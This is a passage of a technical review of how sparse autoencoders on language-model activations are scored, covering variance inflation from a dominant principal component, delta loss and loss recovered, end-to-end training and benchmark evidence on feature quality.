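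One objection is that PC1 should count heavily in the score because the model's predictions depend on it. When Delisle and Tan set every token's value along PC1 to the overall average, the next-token loss of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 2.60 to 4.61. The loss returned to 2.60 when they instead used the average for each position in the text, so a short list of constants can replace PC1 in that model. This fits Sun and colleagues' account of massive activations as fixed biases. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the loss was still 4.44 with position averages, compared with 2.58 for the unedited model, so its PC1 must carry something that position alone does not determine.

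PC1, the direction that holds 97% of GPT-2's variance, is essential to the model's output but adds almost nothing to a probe's accuracy in identifying a text's topic or sentiment. On four text classification tasks, probes averaged 80.02% accuracy on the full activations and 80.04% with PC1 removed. Probes on PC1 alone reached 38%, which is close to chance.

### Why several features rebuild PC1 together

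PC1's dominance also explains why the most damaging features rarely recur when an SAE is retrained. PC1 stays the same from run to run, but many different sets of features can reconstruct it. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most damaging features had no counterpart in the other run, meaning no feature whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with theirs.

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct the part of a model activation along the first principal component (PC1) with one feature that points exactly along PC1, or with several tilted features whose sideways parts cancel. Suppose a model activation has a value of 100 along PC1 and 0 along a second direction. Two features point 60 degrees to either side of PC1, so their directions are (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87). If both features have an activation of 100, they add up to (100, 0) and the reconstruction is perfect. TopK training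 has no penalty on the size of feature activations that would favour the single feature.

Setting the second feature to zero leaves (50, 87), which is too short along PC1 and has a large perpendicular component that the original lacked. Another training run can learn a different angle or a different second direction and reconstruct the activation just as well, so the two runs need not learn the same features.

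Delisle and Tan call such features tiles. Each dictionary had 38 to 106 tiles, about 1% of the features that ever fired. When features were removed one at a time, tiles accounted for 2 to 66 times their proportional share of the total damage. At most 2.6% of a dictionary's tiles recurred in another run, while the few features that pointed almost straight along PC1 recurred every time.

To test whether broken cancellation causes the damage, Delisle and Tan removed only the sideways part of each top-50 feature, leaving the part along PC1 intact. This reproduced 88% to 100% of the average damage in GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models. In Qwen, they also removed all 50 features at once. Removing only the parts along PC1 raised the loss by 4.4, and removing only the sideways parts raised it by 2.0. This fits the explanation, because sideways parts that cancel each other do little harm when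 they are removed together. When one feature is removed alone, most of the damage comes from the other features' sideways parts no longer being cancelled.

A penalty on activation size should discourage tiles, because tilted features need larger activations (a total of 200 in the example, compared with 100 for a single aligned feature). Adding such a penalty to the GPT-2 SAEs raised the share of top-50 features that recur from 6.4% to 94.9% and barely changed L0 or content reconstruction. SAEs that use the baseline loss, which includes this penalty, reached at least 95% in every model tested. But partly aligned features still made up 73% of the top 50 in the penalised GPT-2 SAEs, so the penalty made most of them reproducible without getting rid of them.

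Part of the instability comes from the test. Delisle and Tan also replaced each active feature's value with another of its typical non-zero values instead of zero. The share of top-50 features that recur rose to 83% in GPT-2 but reached only 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B. Leaving each passage's first position out of the loss used to rank features raised GPT-2's share from 5.5% to 70% without any retraining. In the two Gemma models, where PC1 is least dominant, around 90% of the most damaging features already recurred under the original test.

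### Training without PC1

Delisle and Tan subtract the PC1 part of each activation before training and add it back, unchanged, to the SAE's reconstruction. The language model still receives the signal it needs for attention sinks, but the SAE no longer has to reconstruct it. In the affected models, the share of top-50 features that recur rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

Content reconstruction also improved because, in the three models examined, about 63 of a standard SAE's 64 active features pointed partly along PC1 on tokens with massive activations. The gain was largest in Qwen-2.5-7B, where the unexplained share of content variance fell from 33.0% to 21.8%. Replacing the original activations with the reconstruction also raised the model's loss by 44% less than before. Ordinary explained variance rose only from 99.963% to 99.976%. In the other models, content error fell by only 0.8% to 4.9%.

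A simpler correction, without retraining the dictionary, excludes from the importance ranking every feature even slightly aligned with PC1 (a squared cosine of 0.01 or more). This removes at most 4% of live features, and between 77.5% and 96% of the new top 50 recur.

Delisle and Tan tested whether the corrected rankings find better features for steering by trying to switch a model's preferred verb between "is" and "are". They selected five features from the top 50 of each ranking and copied in those features' activations from a sentence whose subject differed in number. As a control, they also copied activations from a sentence in which a different noun changed number. An edit succeeded only if it changed the preferred verb and the control did not.

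| Model | Original ranking | PC1-aligned features excluded | SAE trained without PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 31.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.1% |

The first two columns use the same dictionaries, with the same explained variance, so the choice of features alone raised success in Pythia-1.4B from zero to almost a third. Steering was still unreliable after the correction. Pythia-160M stayed at 0% in all three conditions. On a second task, which required changing the name the model predicts as the recipient of an action, success stayed below 4% in every model except GPT-2, where it reached about 12%.

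### Which layers gain the most

If a dominant PC1 raises explained variance, the score should be inflated at layers with massive activations. In Pythia-1.4B, which has 24 layers numbered from 0, PC1 holds 94% of the variance at layer 3 and 93% at layer 12, but only 11% at layer 23. The total score therefore understates content error by a factor of about 16 at layer 3, 14 at layer 12 and 1.1 at layer 23. This inflation favours the early and middle layers over the last, which works against anyone trying to give deeper layers more weight. The ranking problem follows the same pattern, with 96% of the top-50 features at layer 23 recurring without any repair.

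The inflation can appear within a few layers. In Pythia-160M, PC1's share is 5% at the embedding, 21% after layer 1, 59% after layer 2 and 93% after layer 3. It stays above 87% through layer 8, drops to 45% after layer 10 and rises to 64% after layer 11, the last. In untrained copies of the model, it is between 4% and 5% at every depth, so training creates the dominant direction.

Suppose an SAE rebuilt PC1 perfectly and explained 85% of the content variance at every depth of Pythia-160M. Its overall explained variance would be 86% at the embedding, 99% at layer 4 and 92% at layer 10. Someone reading these scores would conclude that reconstruction improves from the embedding to layer 4 and then worsens by layer 10, even though the SAE rebuilds the content equally well at every depth.

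Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report that one direction dominates from roughly 20% to 85% of the way through a network, though in some models this begins after the first layer. Towards the end, the vectors of ordinary tokens grow until the first token's vector is less than ten times as long as theirs. The researchers also found that probes for several classification tasks did best at 25% to 75% depth. A single token can produce the apparent compression in these layers, so the activations there can still hold plenty of readable information.

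### How far published scores are affected

Much of the inflation disappears if researchers exclude or rescale the extreme tokens. Delisle and Tan computed total and content FVU for several released collections of SAEs. A ratio of content to total FVU of 1 means no inflation. The median ratio was only 1.02 to 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, but about 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2.

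Preprocessing accounts for much of the difference. For one of OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, the ratio is 1.03 on activations rescaled to unit length but 10.9 on the originals. The tests of Gemma Scope and Llama Scope left out special tokens such as the start-of-text marker. In Gemma-2-2B, excluding these tokens lowers PC1's share from 77% to 15%.

Even when the median ratio is low, a high ratio at one layer can reverse the order of layers. Gemma Scope's ratio reaches 1.56 at the middle layer of Gemma-2-9B, which is enough to change the order of three layers. The SAEs below all have about 16,000 features.

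| Gemma-2-9B layer | L0 | Explained variance | Content variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 114 | 77.2% | 76.4% |
| 21 | 127 | 81.9% | 71.8% |
| 35 | 122 | 74.9% | 73.7% |

Layer 21 has the best total score and the worst content score, even though its SAE uses slightly more active features than the other two SAEs.

Qwen Scope, a set of SAEs for Qwen3-8B, shows that extreme tokens can also lower a score. Its developers removed these tokens from the training data, so the SAEs never learned to rebuild them. Delisle and Tan scored the SAEs on all tokens and then without tokens more than five times the median length, which excluded about 0.8% of them. For the SAEs with 50 active features, explained variance was:

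| Qwen3-8B layer | All tokens | Extreme tokens excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −2.1% | 76.0% |
| 18 | 77.5% | 67.1% |
| 30 | 92.6% | 71.6% |

Explained variance appears to rise steeply with depth when measured on all tokens, but without the extreme tokens, the earliest of the three layers has the highest score. Filtering also reduces the ratio of content to total FVU, from a median of about 99 to about 1.03 at layers 7 and 18. The effect depends on the cutoff, since a cutoff of 20 times the median length removes no tokens at layer 30, where the ratio stays near 4.

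Dropping only the first token greatly reduces PC1's share of the variance in some models but not in others. The share falls from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 99.9% to 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B, where other tokens are extreme too. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) also describes sinks in certain models that differ from the first-token kind, so one exclusion rule may not suit every model.

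The length of the test passages also matters, because a short passage gives its first token more weight. One released Pythia-160M SAE scored 97.6% on passages of 128 tokens, 93.7% on 512 and 88.1% on 2,049. The content variance it explained rose slightly over the same range, from 80.6% to 82.2%. Delisle and Tan's own SAEs use passages of at most 128 tokens, so the gaps they report may be larger than the same models would show on long documents.

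Content variance is a fairer basis for comparing layers, but it still gives more weight to directions with higher variance, whether or not later layers use them. Delisle and Tan also trained SAEs on whitened activations, which are rescaled so that most directions have similar variance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, whitening more than doubled the total error but cut the content error by 39%, and the model's loss using the reconstructed activations fell from 2.505 to 2.465. In GPT-2, whitening cut the content error by 1.6%, but the loss rose from 4.114 to 4.136.

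## How reconstruction error affects the model's output

Explained variance counts every unit of squared error equally, but a language model's output is much more sensitive to errors in some directions than in others. An SAE at one layer can therefore explain more variance than an SAE at another layer and still disturb the model's predictions more. Researchers measure this disturbance by replacing a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction while the model runs, which is called splicing.

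### From the spliced layer to the loss

Let $\delta_l = \hat{x}_l - x_l$ be the error that splicing introduces into the residual stream going into layer $l$. The stream carries this error forward. Layer $l$ also reads the altered stream, so it adds something different from what it would otherwise have added. The error after that layer is

$$\delta_{l+1} = \delta_l + \big[F_l(x_l + \delta_l) - F_l(x_l)\big].$$

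The bracketed term can enlarge the error, cancel part of it or leave it almost unchanged, and the same happens at every later layer. Attention also spreads the error to later tokens. Any error left after the last layer changes the scores for the next token.

For a small error, a Taylor expansion relates the change in loss directly to the error $\delta$ at the spliced layer:

$$\Delta L \approx g^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta.$$

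The gradient $g$ gives the rate at which the loss changes as the activation moves in each direction, and the Hessian $H$ gives the curvature, or how quickly that rate changes. Together they summarise how all the later layers turn a small error into a change in loss. The gradient term is positive on some tokens and negative on others, and it averages to zero if the errors have mean zero and are uncorrelated with the gradient. The Hessian term is quadratic in the error, so it does not cancel this way.

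Suppose the directions contribute separately, with no cross terms in $H$. Let $v_i$ be the variance of the activations along direction $i$, $u_i$ the share of that variance that the SAE leaves unexplained, and $h_i$ the curvature of the loss. Then

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum_i v_i u_i}{\sum_i v_i}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\Delta L] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i h_i v_i u_i.$$

Explained variance weights each direction by its variance alone. The loss also weights it by the curvature $h_i$, which measures how sensitive the model is to errors in that direction.

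Suppose one direction has a variance of 100 and a curvature of 0.001, and a second has a variance of 1 and a curvature of 1. One SAE loses half the variance of the first direction and reconstructs the second perfectly, while another reconstructs the first perfectly and loses the second.

| What the SAE loses | Squared error | Explained variance | Average rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the large direction | 50 | 50.5% | ½ × 0.001 × 50 = 0.025 |
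| All of the small direction | 1 | 99.0% | ½ × 1 × 1 = 0.5 |

The SAE with 99.0% explained variance does 20 times as much damage. Training on squared error would nevertheless favour it.

GPT-2 has a direction much like the large one, the first principal component (PC1) of the residual stream before layer 10. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) replaced the activation's value along PC1 with a value from another text at every position except the first. The KL divergence between the original and altered next-token probabilities, which is zero when they are identical, was only 0.01, less than for any of the next 29 principal components. An SAE trained on squared error still reproduced PC1 faithfully, and it had a cluster of 593 features pointing partly away from that direction. An SAE that Braun and colleagues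 trained on the model's output had only two features in that cluster.

The expansion is only a rough guide for real SAE errors, which are often a large fraction of the activation's length. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, moved layer 6 activations progressively further in a fixed direction. The output typically hardly changed at first and then diverged roughly in proportion to the distance, so a single curvature value cannot describe the whole response.

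### Delta loss and loss recovered

Delta loss is the rise in the model's next-token prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. Loss recovered compares that rise with the damage from deleting the activations altogether:

$$\text{delta loss} = L_{\text{spliced}} - L_{\text{intact}}, \qquad \text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{spliced}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{intact}}}.$$

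Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, lists all three losses for a residual-stream SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B on its page *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*. The loss is 2.94 for the intact model, 3.05 with the SAE spliced in and 12.44 with the activations ablated. Delta loss is therefore 0.11, and loss recovered is 9.39/9.50, or 98.8%. The SAE explains only 75% of the variance, with an L0 of about 80.

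Loss recovered is as high as 98.8% mainly because the baseline, ablation, is so weak. Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so a model that gave them all equal probability would have a loss of about 12.45. Gemma's loss under ablation is at least that high. A delta loss of 0.11 raises perplexity from about 18.9 to 21.1, and doubling the delta loss to 0.22 would lower loss recovered only to 97.7%.

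The ablation baseline also makes loss recovered hard to compare between layers, because the denominator can differ between them. Suppose ablation raises the loss by 9.5 at one layer and by 4 at another. An SAE with a delta loss of 0.11 at the first layer scores 98.8%, while one with a delta loss of 0.08 at the second scores 98.0%, even though it raises the loss less.

The problem is worse when the comparison includes the output of a single MLP. If deleting that output raises the loss by only 0.2, an SAE with a delta loss of 0.02 recovers 90% of the loss, even though it raises the loss by less than a fifth as much as the Gemma SAE does. The denominator also depends on whether the ablation sets activations to zero or to their mean.

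Both measures look only at the probability of the token that came next. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, prefers KL divergence because a spliced model could give the correct token the same probability as before while completely changing its other leading candidates. A reader of the post replied that an SAE may not need to preserve every detail of these predictions, because some may be noise not worth explaining. For the Gemma SAE, the choice of measure makes little difference. KL divergence is 0.10 with the SAE and 10.06 with ablation, which gives a score of 99.0%.

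### Where the two kinds of score disagree

Gemma Scope, the predecessor of Gemma Scope 2, includes SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Its paper, *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024), compared SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream in the middle of each model. FVU was roughly the same at all three sites, but delta loss was consistently higher for the residual stream.

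Lieberum and colleagues attribute this to the size of each site's contribution. A single MLP or attention layer usually adds a small fraction of what the residual stream holds, so an error that is large relative to the layer's output is still small relative to the stream. Suppose an MLP's output has 5% as much variance as the stream. An SAE that leaves 20% of that output's variance unexplained introduces an error equal to 1% of the stream's variance. An SAE on the stream itself that also leaves 20% unexplained introduces an error 20 times as large.

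In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (June 2026), He, Wang and colleagues trained SAEs at the same three sites in every layer of the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, which allows a comparison by depth. For the smaller model, they used dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features and target L0s of 80 and 160. Variance explained stayed substantial throughout that model, except for a drop at the layer-2 attention output with the larger dictionary.

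Loss recovery followed a different curve. For SAEs on the residual stream and the MLP outputs, splicing preserved most of the model's performance in the first two layers, much less at layers 2 to 4, and gradually more from layer 5 to layer 27, the last. The drop at layers 2 to 4 is hard to predict from variance explained. He and colleagues suggest that these layers mix features more heavily as the model moves from simple local patterns to more stable representations, but they do not test this explanation.

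In Qwen3-4B, the sites also rank differently on variance explained and loss recovery. SAEs on the attention outputs explained a large share of the variance but preserved the model's performance worst. SAEs on the MLP outputs preserved performance better, although they explained notably less variance in the intermediate layers. In the smaller model, raising the target L0 (the number of active features) had only a limited effect on variance explained, averaged over layers, but generally improved loss recovery.

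The poor results for attention seem to contradict Gemma Scope, where the residual stream had the highest delta loss, but the two papers may be measuring different things. He et al. call their score "Delta LM loss" but describe it as the extent to which the spliced model recovers its original performance. If they divide by the increase in loss from ablation, an attention output whose removal does little harm could score badly despite a small delta loss.

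*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a research log from February 2026, gives weaker evidence that higher explained variance does not always mean a smaller increase in loss. It compares SAEs from the middle of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, with eight active features per token. Explained variance was 80.7% in the smaller model and 96.1% in the larger one, but splicing in the SAE's reconstructions multiplied the loss by 1.66 in the smaller model and 1.77 in the larger one.

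Explained variance was higher in the larger model because variance grew proportionally more than error. Squared error per token rose from 43.7 to 161.3, while variance rose from 227 to 4,131. Cosine similarity between the original and reconstructed activations, which is calculated without dividing by the variance, was lower in the larger model.

The loss comparison is much less reliable. The 95% intervals for the two multipliers overlap widely (1.53 to 1.83 and 1.62 to 1.95), and they reflect only variation in the test text, not variation between training runs, because each condition was trained once. The log's loss score divides by each model's intact loss, so a model with a lower intact loss gets a worse score for the same absolute rise. Each SAE was trained on only 10 million tokens, which left most features inactive at this sparsity.

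With 32 active features, training the SAEs ten times as much lowered the multiplier from 1.27 to 1.10 for the smaller model and from 1.29 to 1.08 for the larger, so the smaller model now had the higher multiplier. With eight active features, the log includes a longer training run only for the smaller model. Training on five times as many tokens halved the excess loss, from 66% to 33%, while explained variance rose by less than six points. The disagreement between the two scores therefore depends partly on how much training the SAE has had.

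### Are SAE errors worse than random errors?

Two errors of the same length can have very different effects if the model is more sensitive to errors in some directions than in others. Gurnee tested this in GPT-2 with residual-stream SAEs and 2 million tokens of text, replacing each activation with the SAE's reconstruction in one run and with a random point at the same distance from the original in another. The reconstruction changed the output more at every layer, with a KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as high. The loss rose two to four times as much.

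Gurnee tested two simple explanations for why SAE reconstruction errors change the model's output more than random errors do, and both failed. The first was that reconstructions tend to be shorter than the original activations, but shortening the originals to the same length barely changed the output. The second was that SAE errors on many tokens might reinforce one another, while independent random errors would not. But when Gurnee altered only the token at position 32, the reconstruction still affected that token's prediction more than twice as much as a random error did.

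The gap varied widely across layers and tokens. Many individual reconstructions changed the model's output about as much as a random error of the same size, while others changed it far more. Tokens with a large gap at one layer tended to have a large gap at others, which suggests that certain contexts are hard for SAEs to reconstruct at several depths. For SAEs on attention outputs, the effect was only 0.9 to 1.7 times that of a random error, which is expected because the splice alters one layer's contribution rather than the whole residual stream.

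The two-direction example shows how such a gap can arise. An SAE that loses the small direction has a squared error of 1 and raises the loss by 0.5. A random error of the same size has, on average, half of its squared error in each direction and raises the loss by about 0.25. In a space of 768 dimensions, a random error spreads over many more directions, including some that the model hardly uses.

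Readers of Gurnee's post raised this objection to the random baseline, and one argued that the result might even count in favour of SAEs. If later layers filter out small amounts of noise in every direction, they would remove most of a random error. They would not remove an error concentrated along a few directions that the model uses, so large effects could be a sign that the SAE had found those directions. Gurnee replied that the effects would then be consistently large, whereas the measured effects varied a great deal.

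Lee and Heimersheim repeated the test with more realistic random errors. They generated pairs of artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones and used the difference within each pair as the direction of the error. These errors fall mostly in directions where activations normally vary. A second baseline used differences between pairs of real activations. Both kinds of error changed GPT-2's output about as much as SAE errors of the same size, and at layer 6 the match was close for SAEs with a range of L0s. Agreement varied considerably at other layers, so the better baselines remove most of the apparent abnormality of SAE errors but leave some dependence on depth unexplained.

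They found that errors matched to the variance of GPT-2's activations did more damage than errors spread evenly over all directions, so high-variance directions are, on average, more sensitive than the rest. Variance is a useful but imperfect guide to sensitivity, and the two-direction example is an extreme case of the mismatch between them.

SAE errors are not random noise. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that a linear function of the original activation predicts about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its length. Larger SAEs also have high error mostly on the same contexts as smaller ones. When the error depends on the activation, the first-order term in the expansion need not average to zero, so curvature may not explain all of the damage to the model's output.

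### Training on the output instead of the activations

Squared error is a convenient training target, but researchers can instead train an SAE to preserve the model's output. Braun and colleagues call this end-to-end training. They insert the SAE into the frozen model, run the remaining layers and adjust the SAE to reduce the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without it. A sparsity penalty still limits the number of active features, but the loss doesn't require the reconstruction to resemble the original activation.

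A spliced model could reach the right output by using later layers in ways that the intact model does not. To discourage this, Braun and colleagues also trained a version with an added penalty on squared error at every later layer, but not at the spliced layer itself. The table compares three SAEs at layer 6 of GPT-2, chosen to have similar delta losses. The last column gives the length of the reconstruction as a fraction of the original's length, excluding the first token of each text.

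| Training target | L0 | Features that ever fire | Delta loss | Relative length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error at layer 6 | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.144 | 0.92 |
| Output only | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.145 | 0.31 |
| Output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.124 | 0.56 |

The SAE trained only on the output needs fewer than half as many active features as the standard SAE to reach the same delta loss. With the same number of active features (L0), both end-to-end versions had less than 45% of the standard SAE's delta loss. But the output-only SAE reconstructs activations very poorly. Its vectors are 69% too short, which would leave a squared error of about 48% of the original squared length even if they pointed in exactly the right direction.

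The model tolerates the shorter vectors because it normalises the residual stream before each attention and MLP step, which largely undoes a change in overall length. However, later layers still add contributions of roughly the usual size to the smaller stream, so new information makes up a larger share of it than usual. Both end-to-end SAEs also reproduced the direction of the activations less accurately than the standard SAE did.

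An SAE can preserve the model's output without finding the features the model uses. With the output-only SAE, activations diverged from the originals at every later layer, and retraining from a different random start produced quite different features. With the SAE that added the later-layer penalty, activations in the later layers were nearly as accurate as with the standard SAE, and the features largely recurred between runs.

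Lee and Heimersheim also found that individual end-to-end features didn't affect the output more than standard ones. They added feature directions, scaled to equal length, to GPT-2's activations at layer 6 and compared how much the output changed. Among SAEs with an L0 of about 30, features from the output-only SAE changed it least. Lee and Heimersheim suggest that these features are spread more evenly over all directions, including directions that affect the output little. Within each type of SAE, features from dictionaries with a lower L0 had stronger effects. A lower L0 normally means lower explained variance, so here the features that changed the output more came from dictionaries with a worse fit.

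End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as standard training in Braun and colleagues' experiments. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) studies a faster compromise that trains on squared error for the first 95% of the tokens and adds the KL term only for the last 5%.

### Why delta loss does not rank layers by importance

Delta loss is a better measure than explained variance of how much an SAE disturbs the model, but it does not measure how much a layer matters. A perfect SAE would have a delta loss of zero at every layer, including those the model cannot do without. A high delta loss can mean that the model is sensitive to errors at that layer, that the SAE reconstructs activations poorly, or both.

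Braun and colleagues' three standard SAEs for GPT-2 can be compared by depth, since each reads the residual stream just before a different layer. All three started with 46,080 features.

| GPT-2 layer | L0 | Delta loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.5 | 0.016 |
| 6 | 69.4 | 0.144 |
| 10 | 74.9 | 0.202 |

Ranking layers by delta loss would put layer 10 first. In Qwen3-1.7B, the same method would put layers 2 to 4 first, because splicing in the SAE there raises the loss most. Neither ranking distinguishes the importance of the layer from the quality of its SAE.

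The effect of a reconstruction error also depends on the layer where the SAE is spliced in. In GPT-2, an error introduced before layer 2 passes through ten more layers, any of which may amplify or cancel it. An error introduced before layer 10 passes through only two, so either is less likely. Two SAEs at different layers can therefore have errors of equal size but different delta losses.

An average over ordinary text can also hide an SAE's failure to preserve a rare behaviour. Suppose a feature matters on one token in 100,000, and an SAE that misses it raises the loss on those tokens by 5. The average loss rises by 0.00005, which is too little to show in figures with two decimal places, like Neuronpedia's. Delta loss also depends on the type of text. Lieberum and colleagues found that Gemma Scope's SAEs had their lowest delta loss on formulaic mathematics problems and their highest on multilingual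 parliamentary proceedings, probably because the SAEs' training text was mostly English.

Delta loss can be negative. When Lieberum and colleagues inserted SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B into its chat version, the chat model sometimes predicted users' prompts better than it did without them. Chat training rewards good replies rather than accurate prediction of what users type, so the chat model alone predicts that text less well than it could. In this case, a lower loss is a sign that the SAE changed the model rather than preserving it.

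On the chat model's own replies, SAEs trained on the base model raised the loss only slightly more than SAEs trained on the chat model, but the gap in FVU was larger. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that chat training adds some features that have little effect on next-token prediction. If so, failing to reconstruct those features lowers explained variance but barely changes delta loss, even though they may be the features that researchers studying chat behaviour most want to find.

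## Whether better reconstruction means better features

Among SAEs trained on the same layer, those with very low explained variance usually have poor features, but high explained variance does not show that the features are good. On synthetic data, where researchers know the true features, three of four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance while finding fewer than a tenth of those features.

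### A feature's share of the variance

An SAE can miss a feature with almost no effect on its explained variance. Suppose a feature fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens, always with activation $a$, along a direction of length 1. If it fires independently of the other features, it adds $p(1-p)a^2$ to the variance of the activations.

A feature that fires on 1 token in 1,000 with an activation of 10 adds 0.001 × 0.999 × 10², or about 0.1, to the layer's variance. If the layer's total variance is 1,000, that is 0.01%, so an SAE that misses the feature might explain 84.99% of the variance instead of 85.00%. A feature with the same activation that fires on half of all tokens adds 25, or 2.5% of the total.

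The formula includes how often and how strongly a feature fires, but not what it does. The rare feature might make the model refuse a dangerous request, while the frequent one might record only that a word is in lower case. Learning the frequent one would still reduce the squared error about 250 times as much.

### Tests with known features

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested how many true features SAEs find, using artificial activations built from known features. Each activation was a 100-dimensional vector, the sum of about 20 features drawn from 3,200 random directions. Every SAE also had 3,200 features and a target L0 of 20, so it was large enough to match every true feature.

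When all the true features were equally common, three types of SAE explained roughly 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of these, BatchTopK, keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens instead of a fixed number on each token. Only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a close match in its dictionary (cosine similarity above 0.8), while an ordinary TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the true features.

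In a more realistic version, the most common features were about 20,000 times as common as the rarest. All four types of SAE now explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

The variance formula helps explain why the SAEs could miss so many features. With the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of the variance, and the rarest half account for less than 1%. An SAE can also approximate an activation without using the true features, because 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions overlap heavily and many different combinations come close to the same vector.

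Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, an artificial dataset by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) with more realistic relationships between features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) describes a version with 16,384 features, of which 10,880 form trees. In a tree, a specific feature can fire only if a more general one does, just as an animal can be a pig only if it is a mammal. The similarity columns below give the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest match in the dictionary.

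| SAE type | Explained variance, L0 of 20 | Similarity, L0 of 20 | Explained variance, L0 of 100 | Similarity, L0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 89.7% | 0.644 | 94.7% | 0.825 |
| BatchTopK | 79.9% | 0.322 | 89.1% | 0.489 |
| JumpReLU | 84.4% | 0.441 | 88.9% | 0.499 |
| Matryoshka | 77.3% | 0.309 | 84.0% | 0.375 |

Here explained variance is a good guide to which dictionary is better. It ranks the eight SAEs in the same order as similarity does, except for one swapped pair of neighbours. But the percentage alone is a poor measure of how well an SAE recovered the features. Three SAEs explain 89% to 90% of the variance, yet their similarities range from 0.489 to 0.644.

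### What SAEBench found in real models

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so researchers test for properties that good features should have. For *SAEBench* (2025), Karvonen, Rager and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and of Pythia-160M. The SAEs had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features, with L0s from 20 to 1,000. They measured reconstruction mainly by loss recovered rather than explained variance, and ran seven other tests.

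| Test | What a good dictionary allows |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing | A single feature identifies a concept, such as the language of a text |
| Absorption | The feature for a concept fires on every example of it, with no unexplained gaps |
| Automated interpretability | A language model describes a feature and then uses the description to predict which texts activate it |
| RAVEL | Changing some features makes the model place Paris in Japan, but it still says that Parisians speak French |
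| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Removing a few features stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Removing the features for one category harms the probe for that category and no others |
| Unlearning | Suppressing some features removes knowledge of dangerous biology but leaves other knowledge intact |

In some comparisons, better reconstruction coincided with better features. Baseline ReLU SAEs had the lowest loss recovered, and every other type beat them on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP. Wider dictionaries generally improved both loss recovered and automated interpretability.

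In other cases, better reconstruction came with worse results on some measures of feature quality. Gated SAEs scored higher than p-anneal SAEs on loss recovered but did worse on absorption. Widening the dictionary made absorption worse for every type of SAE and SCR worse for most. Raising L0 improved reconstruction, RAVEL and TPP, but features were often easier to understand at a lower L0. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise, since no single value was best on every test.

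Through absorption, an SAE can improve its reconstruction by learning a worse feature. Suppose the activation for "pig" contains a "mammal" direction and a "pig" direction. An SAE with a separate feature for each needs two active features to reconstruct it. If the pig feature's direction combines both, one active feature is enough and the mammal feature can stay off. With L0 fixed, the SAE can then activate another feature to reduce error elsewhere. Explained variance rises, but the mammal feature now represents mammals except pigs.

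### Better features with worse reconstruction

Matryoshka SAEs work against absorption by dividing the dictionary into nested groups. Each group, from the smallest to the full dictionary, must reconstruct the activation on its own. The smallest group therefore needs general features, such as "mammal", that still work when more specific ones are unavailable.

This constraint made the full reconstruction slightly worse. Matryoshka SAEs ranked fifth of the seven types on loss recovered at L0s below 100. But they did best on five of the eight tests (absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP) in Gemma 2 2B at L0s of about 40 to 200. Their advantage on SCR did not appear in Pythia-160M, possibly because that small model represents concepts such as professions less clearly.

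The trade-off may be avoidable. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) let each specific feature fire only if its assigned general feature is also active. They report that their SAEs match or beat earlier designs on absorption while reconstructing activations more accurately than TopK SAEs.

The choice of training data can also improve one score at the expense of another. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained some SAEs on randomly chosen activations and others on activations chosen to be as different from one another as possible. The SAEs trained on the varied activations had worse loss recovered, but they scored higher on automated interpretability in 79% of matched comparisons.

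Delisle and Tan's whitening experiment had a similar outcome in Qwen-2.5-7B, though not in GPT-2. In Qwen, the SAE's total error rose but the spliced model's loss fell. However, a lower loss is not direct evidence of better features.

### SAEs trained on random networks

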